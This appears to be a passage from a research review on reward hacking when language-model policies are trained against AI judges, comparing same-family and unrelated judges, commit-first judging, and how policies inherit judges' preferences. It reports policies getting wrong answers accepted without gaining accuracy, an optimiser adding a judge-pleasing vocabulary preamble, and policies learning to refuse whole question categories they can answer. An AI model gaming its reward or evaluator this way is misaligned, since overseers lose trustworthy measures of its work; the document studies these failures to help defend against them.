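Zhou then replaced Qwen with Gemma-3-12B in both roles and ran the loop five times. In three runs, acceptance rose by 16, 21 and 16 percentage points with no detectable change in accuracy, and the gap grew from 0.41 to between 0.56 and 0.63. In the other two, acceptance fell slightly. Whether the same procedure leads to inflation can therefore depend on chance.

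The inflated Gemma runs also produced longer answers. The share that hit the length limit rose from 14% to between 40% and 44%, compared with 12% and 23% in the other two runs. The longer answers coincided with the accepted errors, but it is unclear from the experiment whether the judge rewarded length itself or whether mistakes were harder to spot in longer answers.

### Whether the errors fool only the judge's relatives

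If the policy had learned preferences specific to its own judge, that judge should have accepted its wrong answers much more often than other judges did. Zhou gave five judges the Qwen3-4B policy's answers from before and after training. The last column of the table divides the rise in the share of wrong answers each judge accepted by the share it rejected before training, which is the largest rise possible. For Gemma, this is $(0.918-0.764)/(1-0.764) = 0.65$.

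| Judge | Relation to the policy | False-positive rate before | After | Rise in points | Share of the room left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | Same model | 0.651 | 0.906 | 25.5 | 73% |
| Qwen3-8B | Same series | 0.585 | 0.833 | 24.8 | 60% |
| Qwen3-14B | Same series | 0.569 | 0.766 | 19.7 | 46% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Unrelated | 0.480 | 0.568 | 8.8 | 17% |
| Gemma-3-12B | Unrelated | 0.764 | 0.918 | 15.4 | 65% |

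The three Qwen judges rose the most in percentage points. But Gemma started so high that it could rise by at most 23.6 points, less than the policy's own model rose. As a share of the maximum possible rise for each judge, Gemma's rise was between those of the two smaller Qwen judges and well above that of the largest. The policy's own model had the largest rise on this measure, but the ranking of the other four judges does not follow model family.

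Llama's low figure may come from an unusually mild run. The table has Llama accepting 56.8% of the wrong answers. But on average over the three runs, 65% of the wrong answers satisfied the Qwen, Llama and Gemma judges at once, so Llama's own average must be at least 65%. In the mildest run, only 55% satisfied all three judges, which would allow a figure of 56.8% for Llama. If Llama started near 48% in every run, it lost about a third or more of its room on average, not 17%.

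The Qwen policy was trained only on its own model's verdicts, but it found errors that also convinced judges from unrelated families. Of the 255 answers that judges from all three families newly accepted after training, 117 had been accepted by none of them before. Training therefore did more than expose weaknesses that all the judges had from the beginning.

The same happened when Qwen3-4B judged Gemma's answers. It accepted 34.5% of the untrained Gemma policy's wrong answers, compared with 61.7% and 63.8% in the two inflated runs that Zhou rechecked. In a run without inflation, it accepted 31.0%.

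Comparing both judges on both policies gives a rough estimate of the family effect before training, because it cancels any general difference in strictness. The Gemma judge's acceptance rate was about 11 points higher than Qwen3-4B's on the Qwen policy's errors and about 19 points higher on the Gemma policy's. The difference of about 8 points is the family effect for the two judges combined, an average of about 4 points each. The two policies answered under different length limits and the audits differed in size, so this is only an indication of a modest effect.

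Lu and colleagues found a clearer family pattern in a much larger test that involved no training. They used 37 models as solvers and judges on nine kinds of task. Models that were better at solving the tasks accepted more wrong answers from themselves and their families, but slightly fewer from other families. Judges also accepted more errors from models whose solutions were more like their own, including models from other families. Lu and colleagues count a base model and its further-trained version as two families, so some of their cross-family pairs are related under the definition used here.

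Those results are compatible with Zhou's. Models from the same family may share more mistakes on average, while training against one judge also produces mistakes that convince other judges. Five judges are too few to measure how often family members share mistakes on average, and Lu and colleagues' solvers had not been trained to satisfy a judge.

A judge can accept a wrong number because the working looks plausible, because the wording is familiar, or because it did not check, and these false-positive rates do not separate the three causes. The spread to unrelated judges fits plausible working or a failure to check better than a preference for Qwen's wording that only Qwen judges have. Judges from several families could still favor the same wording.

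Zhou also trained a Qwen policy with a Llama judge. The final gap was 0.40 ± 0.09 over three runs, compared with 0.74 on the full test set when Qwen judged itself. These final gaps alone don't show how much damage the unrelated judge prevented, because the Llama judge was stricter from the start. It accepted 48% of the untrained policy's wrong answers, while Qwen accepted 65%. Since the untrained policy's accuracy was 21%, the gap under the Llama judge before training could have been at most $0.79 \times 0.48$, or 0.38.

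The Llama-judged gap may therefore have grown very little, while the self-judged gap grew by 0.23. But the Llama-judged gap may also have grown considerably, if the Llama judge initially rejected many correct answers too. The final gap alone is not evidence for or against Zhou's view that an unrelated judge fails as a defence. A fair comparison would match the two judges' strictness before training and then measure how much each gap grows.

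A judge's strictness depends heavily on the prompt. In a separate test, Zhou had judges choose among 16 programs for each of 120 coding problems and compared their acceptance of the chosen programs with hidden test results. For Llama, the gap between the two was −0.106 with strict instructions and +0.722 with lenient ones. A change of this size could easily reverse the order of the two training arms.

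### Making the judge answer first

Zhou told the Qwen3-4B judge to work out the answer itself and to reject the candidate when unsure. It still accepted 71.9% of the trained policy's wrong answers. Zhou then required the judge to write down its own answer before comparing it with the candidate, and counted the candidate as accepted only if the two matched. The false-positive rate fell to 1.2%, or about one wrong answer in an audit of 128 questions. The judge could see the candidate in both versions. A Llama judge that also had to write down its answer first accepted 3.5% of wrong answers.

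With this rule, a wrong answer passes only if the judge makes the same mistake. If the judge solves 93% of the problems and reaches its answers independently, its false-positive rate should be at most about 7%. The earlier rate of 71.9% is about ten times that, so those verdicts cannot have come from independent solutions. Zhou concludes that seeing a candidate answer anchors the judge, which then scores how plausible it looks instead of whether it is correct.

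Part of the improvement may come from extra reasoning rather than from the judge's independence. In the Gemma experiment, the ordinary judge could write 256 tokens, while the judge that solved each problem independently had its reasoning mode on and could write 2,048.

The procedure also worked as a training reward. Zhou had Qwen3-4B solve each problem without seeing the policy's answer and rewarded the policy when the final answers matched. Over three runs, the judge accepted none of about 380 wrong answers. With the ordinary reward, the false-positive rate on the same questions rose from 65% to 89%. The policy and judge were still the same model, so a judge from another family was not needed to prevent the inflation. Accuracy stayed roughly flat, as it had with the answer key.

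A reward based only on matching final answers also can't be higher for familiar wording, because the policy gets the same reward whether or not it phrases its working like the judge. For the same reason, it would have no incentive to explain its answer clearly.

The remedy works only if the judge can solve the task, a program can match the answer, and the judge's errors differ from the policy's. A weak judge can widen the gap by committing to a wrong answer. In Zhou's coding test, having the judge commit to an answer first reduced the gap from 0.378 to 0.227 for Qwen3-8B but increased it from 0.588 to 0.637 for Qwen3-1.7B, whose own programs were mostly wrong. The policy wrote its programs with full reasoning, so suppressed reasoning does not fully explain the gap, although the test selected finished programs and did not train a model.

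Gozel (2026), in *Commit-first LLM judging inherits the judge's own errors*, found the same dependence in a stronger model. Claude Sonnet 5 wrote programs in twelve batches of eight, building each batch on the best two programs so far. Half of each program's score came from visible tests and half from Claude Opus 4.8, a judge from the same series. Hidden tests measured whether the programs were correct.

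On a task about merging intervals of numbers, the judge gave scores of at least 0.8 to many programs that failed the hidden tests: 90 of 96 in one run and 93 of 96 in another. It cited the faulty line as a reason for a perfect score. When the judge had to commit to its own solution first, no failing program scored 0.8 or higher in either run.

On a second task, parsing written durations, the judge's own solution was wrong. Having the judge commit to its solution first raised the number of high-scoring faulty programs from 37 and 41 to 50 and 75. One run ended with programs that passed 66.7% of the hidden checks, the same score as the judge's solution. The other recovered to 95.8%, so a wrong judge does not always limit the programs to its own score.

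Gozel suggests first testing the judge by having it solve a few tasks and scoring its solutions with hidden checks. Opus solved the interval task in only one of three attempts, so the perfect result on that task depended partly on which solution it happened to commit to. Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, solved it in all three. Even when Haiku judged without first committing to a solution, only 4 of the 96 programs scored high but failed the hidden tests. Neither model solved the duration task. Testing a judge this way costs pennies, but a developer still needs reliable checks for some of the tasks.

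Gozel, who is founding a company that assesses automated judges, also examined the default configurations in eight evaluation frameworks. None of the 24 relevant configurations made the judge commit to an answer before seeing the candidate, and nine prompted it to reason step by step after seeing the candidate. Three other configurations were for subjective tasks, where Gozel thinks it isn't clear what committing to an answer in advance would mean. Zhou suggests that a judge could commit to a list of criteria for such tasks but leaves this to future work. Because these tasks have no final answer to match, a judge's preferences in wording can still affect the reward.

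## One policy trained against judges of several families and sizes

Zhou compared a policy that judged itself with one judged by Llama, but the two judges differed in strictness from the start, so the comparison could not isolate the effect of the judge's relation to the policy. Wang trained two small policies against frozen judges from three developers, keeping the problems and the training recipe the same. The main question was whether the speed at which a policy learns to exploit its judge depends on the judge's own skill or on how much more skilled the judge is than the policy. Seven of the experiments pair one policy with judges from different families, so they also provide evidence about family effects.

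### Measuring how far a judge is fooled

The policies are the 0.5- and 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 base models, briefly fine-tuned on 2,000 solved GSM8K problems. With greedy decoding, they solved 33% and 61% of 200 held-out problems. The judges have 0.6 to 8 billion parameters and come from the Qwen series, the Llama series and the Allen Institute for AI's OLMo 2 series. Wang tested 12 policy–judge pairs, with two to four training runs each. Each GRPO step used eight answers to each of eight problems, with no KL penalty. The judge saw no reference solution and had to give a one-word verdict without first writing out any reasoning.

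For each cell, Wang set a cut-off score that 80% of the untrained policy's correct answers passed, and counted a wrong answer as accepted if it passed too. The judges therefore start out equally generous to correct answers. The cut-off affects only the measurements, since the reward is the judge's continuous score. If $f_0$ is the false-positive rate before training and $f_t$ the rate at step $t$, the *fooled fraction* is

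$$h_t = \frac{f_t - f_0}{1 - f_0}$$

This is the share of initially rejected errors that the judge no longer rejects, calculated as in the last column of the table of Zhou's judges. With the smaller policy, the 7-billion-parameter (7B) Qwen judge accepted 16% of wrong answers at first and 47% in steps 101 to 150, which gives a fooled fraction of $(0.47-0.16)/0.84 = 0.37$. The *onset* is the first step at which the fooled fraction reaches a threshold, here 0.5, and stays at or above it for two consecutive five-step windows. The *plateau* is the average fooled fraction over steps 101 to 150.

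Wang measures a judge's skill by its AUC, the probability that it scores a random correct answer from the untrained policy above a random wrong one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.

### More accepted answers, but not more correct ones

Averaged over its runs, no cell gained more than 4 percentage points in greedy accuracy on the held-out problems. The judge's acceptance of those answers rose in all 11 cells where Wang logged it. Under the 3B Qwen judge, acceptance of the smaller policy's answers rose from 57% to 91% while accuracy fell from 33% to 25%. The 1B OLMo judge ended up accepting nearly every answer, although only 2% were correct. With the 7B Qwen judge, accuracy ended unchanged and acceptance rose from 47% to 58%. Zhou had found the same pattern with a model judging itself, and these runs show it with separate, frozen judges.

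A control used rewards from the answer key to show how much of the flat accuracy is due to the judges. After 150 steps, the larger policy had gained 5.4 percentage points on 500 held-out problems (95% interval 1.3 to 9.6), and the smaller policy had gained 2.2 points (−1.5 to 5.9). The recipe could therefore improve the larger policy, but judge rewards produced no detectable improvement. The smaller policy's steep losses under weak judges are evidence against those judges, but its flat accuracy is not evidence against any particular judge, because even correct rewards produced no clear gain in that time.

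One accepted answer came from the larger policy after 57 training steps against the 7B Qwen judge. In the problem, Randy drew 5 pictures, Peter drew 3 more than Randy, and Quincy drew 20 more than Peter. The policy correctly found 8 pictures for Peter and 28 for Quincy, but it added 5 + 8 + 28 and got 31 instead of 41. The judge gave this solution 0.82 out of 1.

Most of the accepted errors were less simple. An AI agent classified a sample of 220 and found that 127 had the wrong plan, such as a missing step. Another 54 were arithmetic slips and 28 were misreadings of the problem. Arithmetic slips were about as common under the 7B Qwen judge as under the smaller Qwen judges. Accepted wrong answers were shorter than rejected ones in 11 of the 12 cells and about as long in the other, so the policies had not simply learned to write longer answers.

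These are errors of content, but fluent writing may have helped them get past the judge. On a problem whose answer is 12,000, the untrained small policy gave a terse solution ending in 14,500, which the 3B Qwen judge scored at 0.32. After 22 steps of training, the policy wrote a more fluent solution ending in 1,550, which the judge scored at 0.68. This single pair cannot show whether the more fluent wording raised the score, because the steps of the solution also changed.

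### Judge skill as a rival explanation

Judges with a higher AUC tended to be fooled less. Across the 12 cells, the rank correlation between AUC and the plateau was −0.69 (95% interval −0.94 to −0.14). That interval is too narrow because it treats cells that share a policy or a judge as independent. Within each series, the larger judge also had the lower plateau, though for OLMo the interval for the difference reaches zero.

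The judge's skill relative to the policy could also matter. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, argue that exploitation worsens when the judge is weaker than the policy. They trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class against a smaller judge from the same family, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. Accuracy on new maths problems peaked at 72.6%, compared with 77.3% for training on the answer key, and then declined while the reward kept rising. This happened faster with an even weaker judge. Training against a same-family judge can therefore improve a policy for a while, which Wang's small policies did not clearly show. But replacing a judge with a weaker one changes both its skill and how that skill compares with the policy's, so either could explain the result.

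In Wang's cells, the 3B Qwen judge had a larger lead over the small policy than the 7B Qwen judge had over the larger one, whether measured by parameters or by skill at the start. If the lead protected a judge, the 3B judge should have held out at least as long. Instead, the small policy reached the halfway mark in about 26 steps and plateaued at 0.82, while the larger policy took about 90 steps and plateaued at 0.41. A second planned pair of cells differed in the same direction, but 12 cells were too few to separate skill from lead statistically.

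The policy's size had no consistent effect in Wang's runs. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) likewise found that 1.2B and 6B policies over-optimised a fixed reward model about equally. But in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026), where the reward model reasoned before scoring, an 8B policy's quality began to fall after about 130 steps and a 4B policy's after about 320. Results for a 0.5B policy may therefore not hold for much larger ones.

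### The small policy against seven judges

The smaller policy met seven judges, three of them from its own series.

| Judge | AUC | False-positive rate before training | Steps until half fooled | Plateau |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 0.740 | 0.45 | 19 | 0.98 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 0.844 | 0.27 | 26 | 0.82 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.885 | 0.16 | 192 | 0.37 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.762 | 0.45 | 39 | 0.83 |
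| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.842 | 0.28 | 44 | 0.67 |
| OLMo 2 1B | 0.759 | 0.43 | 19 | 0.99 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 0.829 | 0.27 | 25 | 0.85 |

The figure of 192 steps is mostly extrapolation, since only one of the four runs with the 7B Qwen judge crossed the halfway mark.

Lu and colleagues found that judges accept more errors from solvers that resemble them, which gives a reason to expect Qwen judges to do worst here. At 3B, the policy fooled the Qwen judge sooner than the Llama judge, in 26 steps instead of 39, but it fooled both about equally deeply. The difference in speed also depends on the threshold. At a fooled fraction of 0.3, the onsets were 17 and 19 steps, too close to distinguish. At 7B to 8B, the Qwen judge did best, at 0.37, followed by Llama at 0.67 and OLMo at 0.85. This order is the reverse of what a family penalty alone would predict.

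The judges also differed in skill. The 7B Qwen judge had the highest AUC and the lowest initial false-positive rate, so its plateau might have been even lower without its kinship to the policy. The 3B pair is weak evidence for this, because the Qwen judge was clearly more skilled than the Llama judge but did no better in the end.

Grouping the judges by AUC instead of size removes some of this problem. Qwen 3B, Llama 8B and OLMo 7B have AUCs between 0.829 and 0.844 and similar initial false-positive rates. Their plateaus are 0.82, 0.67 and 0.85, respectively. Among the judges with AUCs between 0.740 and 0.762, Qwen 1.5B plateaus at 0.98, Llama 3B at 0.83 and OLMo 1B at 0.99. In both groups, Llama has the lowest plateau, and the related Qwen judge is close to the unrelated OLMo judge. Qwen's plateau is about 0.05 or 0.06 above the average of the other two, but those two differ from each other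 by 0.16 or more. These results are compatible with a small family penalty but are weak evidence for one.

With the larger policy, one more pair of judges has nearly equal AUCs: Qwen3 0.6B at 0.702 and Llama 3B at 0.697. The Qwen3 judge reached a fooled fraction of 0.3 after 18 steps and plateaued at 0.98, while the Llama judge took 34 steps and plateaued at 0.80. Qwen3 is treated here as related to the policy, so this result suggests a penalty for using a related judge. It could equally reflect whatever made Llama harder to fool than OLMo with the smaller policy, and Wang did no training run that paired the larger policy with an OLMo judge.

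Even an exact match on AUC would be an imperfect control, because Wang computed AUC on the policy's own answers. If a Qwen judge already gives Qwen's wrong answers unusually high scores, that bias lowers its AUC. Comparing it with an unrelated judge of the same AUC then hides the part of the family effect that existed before training and leaves only what training adds.

AUC also barely reflects rare errors. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, trained a policy against judges that sometimes accept empty answers, such as a lone bracket. They predicted which flaw the policy would exploit first by multiplying how often the untrained policy wrote each kind of empty answer by how often the judge accepted it. The product was a better predictor than either factor alone, while the judge's overall accuracy was a poor one. A judge from the policy's own family could therefore be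 easier to exploit if the policy happens to produce the errors that the judge misses, even if the judge ranks typical answers well. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025) similarly found that model-based verifiers were more accurate than rule-based ones in static tests but easier to exploit in training.

Wang also tested whether the errors found against Qwen judges would fool an unrelated judge, by having Llama 3B score accepted wrong answers from those runs. For errors that had passed the 1.5B Qwen judge, Llama's fooled fraction was 0.05 with the smaller policy's answers and −0.18 with the larger one's. The negative value means that Llama accepted these errors less often than the untrained policy's errors. The fractions were higher for errors that had passed the 3B and 7B judges, ranging from 0.07 to 0.36. For at least some judges, then, the errors transferred to an unrelated judge less well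 than in Zhou's self-play runs. Without scores from other Qwen judges on the same answers, one can't tell whether the errors would fool Qwen judges in general or only the one used in training.

### A blind test on three more judges

Wang used three held-out judges, Llama 8B and the two OLMo models, to test whether measurements made before training can predict the plateau. Wang first screened eight candidate measures on eight cells with Qwen2.5 judges and Llama 3B, using AUC as one of three baselines. The best candidate was the slope relating an answer's correctness to the judge's Yes-minus-No score before rescaling. Its absolute rank correlation with the plateau was 0.95, compared with 0.76 for AUC. Wang recorded a cryptographic hash of the choice and its fitted line, so that neither could change unnoticed, and then trained the smaller policy four times against each held-out judge.

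The slope put Llama 8B and OLMo 7B in the wrong order, and its predictions of the three plateaus were off by 0.188 on average. AUC ordered all three correctly, with an average error of 0.095, but a random ordering of three judges would be correct one time in six. Wang calls the test inconclusive.

The slope probably failed because it mostly reflects how widely a judge's raw scores spread, which differs between families. AUC avoids this problem because it depends only on how the judge ranks the answers, but its accuracy still varied. Its prediction was off by only 0.02 for Llama 8B, while OLMo 7B was fooled by 0.16 more than predicted. An unrelated judge can therefore miss its expected plateau by more than the possible family penalty in the groups above. None of the three new judges was a Qwen model, so the test couldn't show whether related judges miss their expected plateaus in a consistent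 direction.

### Separating family from skill

The main gap in Wang's design is that both policies are Qwen models. A judge's family and its general robustness therefore cannot be separated, however many judges are added. With a second policy from the Llama series, each judge would face one relative and one stranger. Writing $h_{QL}$ for the plateau of a Qwen policy with a Llama judge, and so on, the average family penalty would be

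$$\tfrac{1}{2}\left[(h_{QQ} - h_{QL}) - (h_{LQ} - h_{LL})\right]$$

Suppose the Qwen judge has a plateau of 0.40 with the Qwen policy and 0.35 with the Llama policy, while the Llama judge has 0.65 and 0.70. The Qwen judge is much harder to fool with either policy, but the formula gives $\tfrac{1}{2}(-0.25 + 0.35) = 0.05$ because each judge does slightly worse with the policy from its own family. An experimenter with only the Qwen policy would see 0.40 against 0.65 and conclude that sharing a family helps the judge. Prasad and colleagues used the same logic when they compared two judges on unrelated agents before looking at each judge's own family.

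Two judges with plateaus near 0.98 would show almost no penalty even if one existed, so the subtraction works only if the judges are hard enough to fool that their plateaus stay well below 1. The judges should also be similarly skilled, as measured on answers from a third family, which favours neither. They should use the same prompt and the same amount of reasoning, and the policies should start with similar accuracy. Wang's proposals for further work include more judge sizes, a second task, and a judge from the policy's family that is smaller than the policy, but not explicitly a policy from another family. Yue and Vance trained both a Qwen and a Llama policy on factual questions, but none of their judges was a Llama model.

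Such an experiment can take little compute. In Wang's blind test, a four-run cell with the 0.5B policy took between 2.5 and 4.4 hours on a single Nvidia A100 GPU.

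## Which of a judge's tastes the trained model keeps

A judge scores answers only during training, so its preferences affect the policy's later answers only if they carry over to new questions. Yue and Vance studied this in 814 GRPO runs with two policies, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. When a judge rewarded a particular wrong answer, the policy usually learned that answer only for that question. But when a judge favoured a form of answer, or rejected most answers to one kind of question, the policy behaved accordingly on questions it had never seen.

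### Questions a policy may decline

The policies answer short factual questions from memory or reply "I don't know". An accepted answer scores 1, a rejected answer 0 and an abstention 0.5, so answering has a higher expected score than abstaining only when the chance of acceptance is above one half. Each run uses 750 training questions from one of three public collections (TriviaQA, PopQA or NQ-open) and about 750 test questions.

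Five openly downloadable models with 8 to 13 billion parameters serve as judges: Qwen3.5, Mistral-Nemo, Gemma 4, OLMo 2 and Granite 3.3. Each judge receives a question and an answer, without a reference answer, and gives a probability that the answer is correct. Only the Qwen judge is related to either of the two policies; it is a newer model from the Qwen policy's series. For comparison, the researchers also use the answer key, a much stronger judge (Claude Sonnet 5.5), a Qwen judge given the reference answer, and artificial graders with planted errors.

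A judge accepts an answer if it assigns a high enough probability to the answer being correct. At the default threshold of 0.5, the Qwen judge accepted 70% of the untrained Qwen policy's answers on PopQA and 80% of the untrained Llama policy's, including many wrong ones. The policies learned to answer almost everything. To teach abstention, the researchers raised each judge's threshold until it accepted 50% or 35% of the untrained policy's answers. At the strictest setting, a judge rejects many answers that it rates as very probably correct. For example, the Qwen judge rejected "Rome" as the capital of the Roman Republic because it gave the answer a probability of 0.96 and the threshold was 0.98.

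### Wrong answers learned one at a time

Yue and Vance call the policy trained with a judge that judge's "own student", even if the two come from different model families. For example, a Llama policy trained with the OLMo judge is the OLMo judge's own student. On training questions, a judge accepted its own student's wrong answers 34 percentage points more often than other judges did. On new questions, the difference was only 3 points.

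The policies had memorised which wrong answers earned a reward. The clearest evidence comes from a grader with no pattern to learn. It computes an arbitrary but fixed number from each question and answer, and accepts a wrong answer if that number falls within a range covering 35% of the possible values. After training, this grader accepted 83–85% of the policies' wrong answers on training questions and 35–36% on new ones, the rate expected by chance. Each question came up about five times in a run, so a policy could happen to give a rewarded answer and repeat it the next time.

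In Zhou and Wang's maths experiments, by contrast, the policies also got more wrong answers accepted on new problems. This may be because a policy can reuse a convincing way of laying out its working on any maths problem, while a two-word reply to a trivia question contains little besides the fact itself.

Correct verdicts on single answers hardly generalised to new questions either. Yue and Vance compared the trained policies with a rule that needs no training. The rule samples 32 answers to each question from the untrained policy and abstains on the questions where they agree least, as often as the trained policy abstains. On a 100-point scale, policies trained with the answer key scored 0.8 points below the rule. Those trained with Claude Sonnet scored 0.3 points above it and those trained with the judge that saw the reference answers 1.0 point above it, but neither gain was statistically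 clear. The graders' knowledge led to corrections on only about one in a hundred new questions. A grader can only reward answers that the policy already produces, and it isn't available when the policy answers a new question.

### The form of an answer

To test whether a preference for form spreads, the researchers built a grader that accepts every right answer and 80% of the wrong answers that are at least five words long. In all eight runs, four with each policy, the habit of giving long answers spread to new questions. The table compares this planted error with others and with the judges' own errors.

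| What the grader did | Effect on new questions, as a share of the effect on training questions |
|---|---|
| Accepted wrong answers chosen arbitrarily | 1% |
| Accepted wrong answers that other judges reject | 9% |
| Accepted wrong answers that judges in general accept | 26% |
| Accepted long wrong answers | 67% |
| Rejected right answers to eight types of question | 77–87% |

The 9% and 26% in the table show that the trained model keeps less of a judge's distinctive tastes than of the tastes judges share. The form of the answer and the kind of question explain about half to two thirds of the shared tastes.

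A real judge also changed the form of a policy's answers. Llama policies trained with the OLMo judge began to answer NQ-open questions in full sentences, although the prompt asked for only a few words. Their answers grew from 15 characters to 29 at the default threshold and 32 at the strictest.

The longer answers were often better. Of the questions that Llama had previously got wrong and still answered, it got 34% right at the default threshold and 37% at the strictest, compared with 12% after training with the answer key. Claude Sonnet checked the answers that did not match the key. Yue and Vance read fourteen of the changed answers and found that most gave a corrected year or place in a full sentence, though Sonnet's grading was too lenient on a few. Writing a sentence may help the model recall a fact because it generates more text before it gives the answer.

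These runs come closest to showing that a policy drifts toward its judge's style. Most other training experiments only count the errors the judge accepts. Here the form of the answers visibly changed, and the change carried over to new questions. However, the researchers did not compare the new sentences with OLMo's own writing or measure how probable they were under the judge. OLMo may write this way itself, or a full sentence may just be easier for it to assess than a bare name.

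The drift also arose with the OLMo judge, which is unrelated to Llama, and with the grader that rewarded long answers, which was only a rule and had no model family. A visible feature such as length can therefore spread even when the policy and grader are unrelated. The hidden animal preferences in Kim and Choi's experiment, by contrast, spread only when the judge was built from the policy's own starting model. The related judge did not stand out here either. Of the six combinations of grader, policy and question set that beat the 32-sample rule by more than 2 points, five involved the OLMo judge, one involved the long-answer rule, and none involved the Qwen judge.

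The KL penalty probably limited how much the form of the answers could change. In one of three runs without it, a smaller Granite policy answered 590 of 718 new questions with the same invented sentence, which its judge accepted.

### A judge's favourite vocabulary

A system can also fit its judge's phrasing without changing the model's weights. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes automated systems for reviewing contracts and code in which one language model, the optimiser, rewrites another model's prompt and keeps the changes that raise that model's score. In one of these systems, an agent flagged faulty contract clauses and explained why, and a judge compared the agent's explanation with a human reviewer's.

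The judge weighted certain standard terms heavily. The optimiser rewrote the prompt so that the agent began every explanation with a fixed preamble full of those terms. The share of explanations that passed rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the agent identified defects no more precisely than before.

The direction of the effect is clear, but its size is uncertain. Each set of compliance cases had only 9 to 19 cases, and Wahi reports single runs. No single set of that size can produce both 23.1% and 80.0%, so the two rates probably cover different cases. All the models came from one developer's family, so there was no unrelated judge for comparison, and the results can't show whether being related to the judge made the vocabulary easier to find.

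Wahi keeps some cases hidden from the optimiser to detect overfitting. This would not reveal the preamble if the same judge scored the hidden cases, because the preamble works with any explanation. A developer would need a measure that doesn't depend on the wording, such as the agent's precision in finding defects.

### Twelve verdicts and a lost category

Training with strict judges also made the policies stop answering whole kinds of question. Yue and Vance noticed that the judges rejected many correct answers about the capitals of former states, such as Yugoslavia and the Ottoman Empire. They wrote a test on the capitals of 270 former states and 65 present-day ones, none of which appeared in training. Before training, Llama correctly named 187 of the former-state capitals and all 65 of the present-day ones. After training with the Qwen judge at its strictest setting, it replied "I don't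 know" to 98% of the former-state questions it had been able to answer, but to only 1% of the present-day ones.

The policy could still name most of the capitals. When the researchers prevented it from writing "I don't know", it correctly answered 94% of the questions it had refused.

Only 17 of the 750 training questions asked about the capital of a former state. Llama answered 12 of them correctly, but the judge rejected 11 of those answers. To test whether so few verdicts could cause the loss, the researchers replaced the judge with a fixed record of the rejections it made at a more lenient setting, where it accepted as many answers as the answer key did. They then changed only the verdicts on the 12 correct answers.

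Averaged over three runs, Llama refused to answer on 5% of the former-state capitals it knew when all twelve were accepted and 90% when all twelve were rejected. The lowest rate in any run with rejections was 79%, and the highest in any other run was 13%. In both conditions, the policies abstained on only 6–8% of the ordinary test questions, so their total abstention rate would not have revealed the lost category.

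The policies treated former and present-day states more differently than the judges did. At the strictest setting, the OLMo judge rejected 84% of Llama's correct answers about former states and 46% of those about present-day states. The Llama policy trained with it refused 89% of questions about former states and 5% of those about present-day states. The reward for abstaining may explain this. If a policy can recognise only which kind of state a question is about, answering earns 0.16 on average for former states and 0.54 for present-day states. Since "I don't know" earns 0.5, the policy does best by refusing every question about former states and answering every question about present-day ones. This can't be the full explanation, because a similar expected-reward rule failed to account for the differences between judges.

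The effect extended beyond capitals. On 2,569 new questions, Llama policies trained with the strict judges refused 83% of the "In what country is X?" questions that the untrained model answered correctly and consistently. Policies trained with an equally strict grader that rejected right answers at random refused 42%. It is unclear whether judges create similar gaps in open-ended tasks. Two judges scored responses to harmless and harmful requests, but their rejections of harmless answers did not cluster in particular categories, so the researchers trained no policies on that task.

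A grader that applied the same rule to every kind of question avoided most of the loss. The researchers sampled 32 answers to each training question from the untrained policy. If at least 20 agreed, the grader used that answer as the key. Otherwise, it rewarded only "I don't know". Averaged over both policies and all three collections, this form of sharpening scored only 0.2 points lower than training with the real answer key. With this grader, Llama refused 11% of the former-state capitals it knew, compared with 42% under the Qwen judge at the more lenient setting, although individual runs with that judge ranged from 10% to 68%.

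Training on the policy's own majority answers works less well if the policy is overconfident. On TriviaQA, when 20 to 25 of the Qwen policy's samples agreed on an answer, that answer was right only 47% of the time. The policy learned to answer too often and scored 3.4 points below one trained with the answer key.

### Two policies under the same judge

Under the Qwen judge, the Qwen policy refused to name 82% of the former-state capitals it knew, compared with 98% for Llama, so a shared family does not seem to have made the loss worse. The table shows refusals under four judges at their strictest setting. The last two columns give the gap in refusals between former-state and present-day capitals, minus the same gap when rejections were random and led to about as many abstentions overall.

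| Judge | Qwen policy refused | Llama policy refused | Qwen's gap beyond random rejections | Llama's gap beyond random rejections |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 | 82% | 98% | 61 points | 50 points |
| Mistral-Nemo | 64% | 94% | 31 points | 36 points |
| Gemma 4 | 56% | 91% | 36 points | 48 points |
| OLMo 2 | 53% | 89% | 36 points | 41 points |

Qwen's lower refusal rate under the Qwen judge, 82% against Llama's 98%, reflects a difference between the policies, not protection from a shared family. Llama refused more than Qwen under every judge. It also refused more when the grader rejected right answers at random, refusing 54% of the former-state capitals while Qwen refused 18%. With fixed verdicts copied from the Mistral judge and all twelve known training answers rejected, Llama refused 97% and Qwen 76%. That 21-point gap arose without a related judge and is slightly larger than the 16-point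 gap under the Qwen judge.

The last two columns are less favourable to the related judge. The Qwen policy had the larger gap only under the Qwen judge, as expected from a family effect. But the Llama policy had little room for a larger gap, because random rejections alone gave it one of 47 points. The Qwen judge could add at most 53 points to that, and it added 50. For the Qwen policy, it could have added 83 points and added 61.

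The Qwen judge was also the harshest on former states, rejecting all twelve of the Qwen policy's known training answers, while the other three judges rejected between seven and ten. It was no harsher on the Qwen policy than on Llama, accepting 13% of each policy's correct answers about former states in the test. The Qwen judge's harshness and Llama's lack of room could together produce the pattern without a family effect, but they don't rule one out.

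Before training, the Qwen judge was no more lenient toward the Qwen policy's errors than toward Llama's either. At the default threshold on PopQA, it accepted 33% of the Qwen policy's wrong answers and 49% of Llama's. The Mistral judge, unrelated to both, accepted 36% and 55%, and the Gemma and OLMo judges also accepted a larger share of Llama's errors than of Qwen's. Llama was wrong about half as often as Qwen on these questions, so its errors may have been harder to spot.

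## Replacing a same-family judge with one from another family

A developer who distrusts a related judge can use one from another company. Zhou's and Wang's experiments don't isolate the effect of that swap, because their judges also differed in strictness or skill. In two papers from 2026, researchers swapped the judge and left the rest of the procedure unchanged. In a third, researchers kept the related judge and checked its scores against those of an unrelated judge.

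### A prompt tuned to its judge

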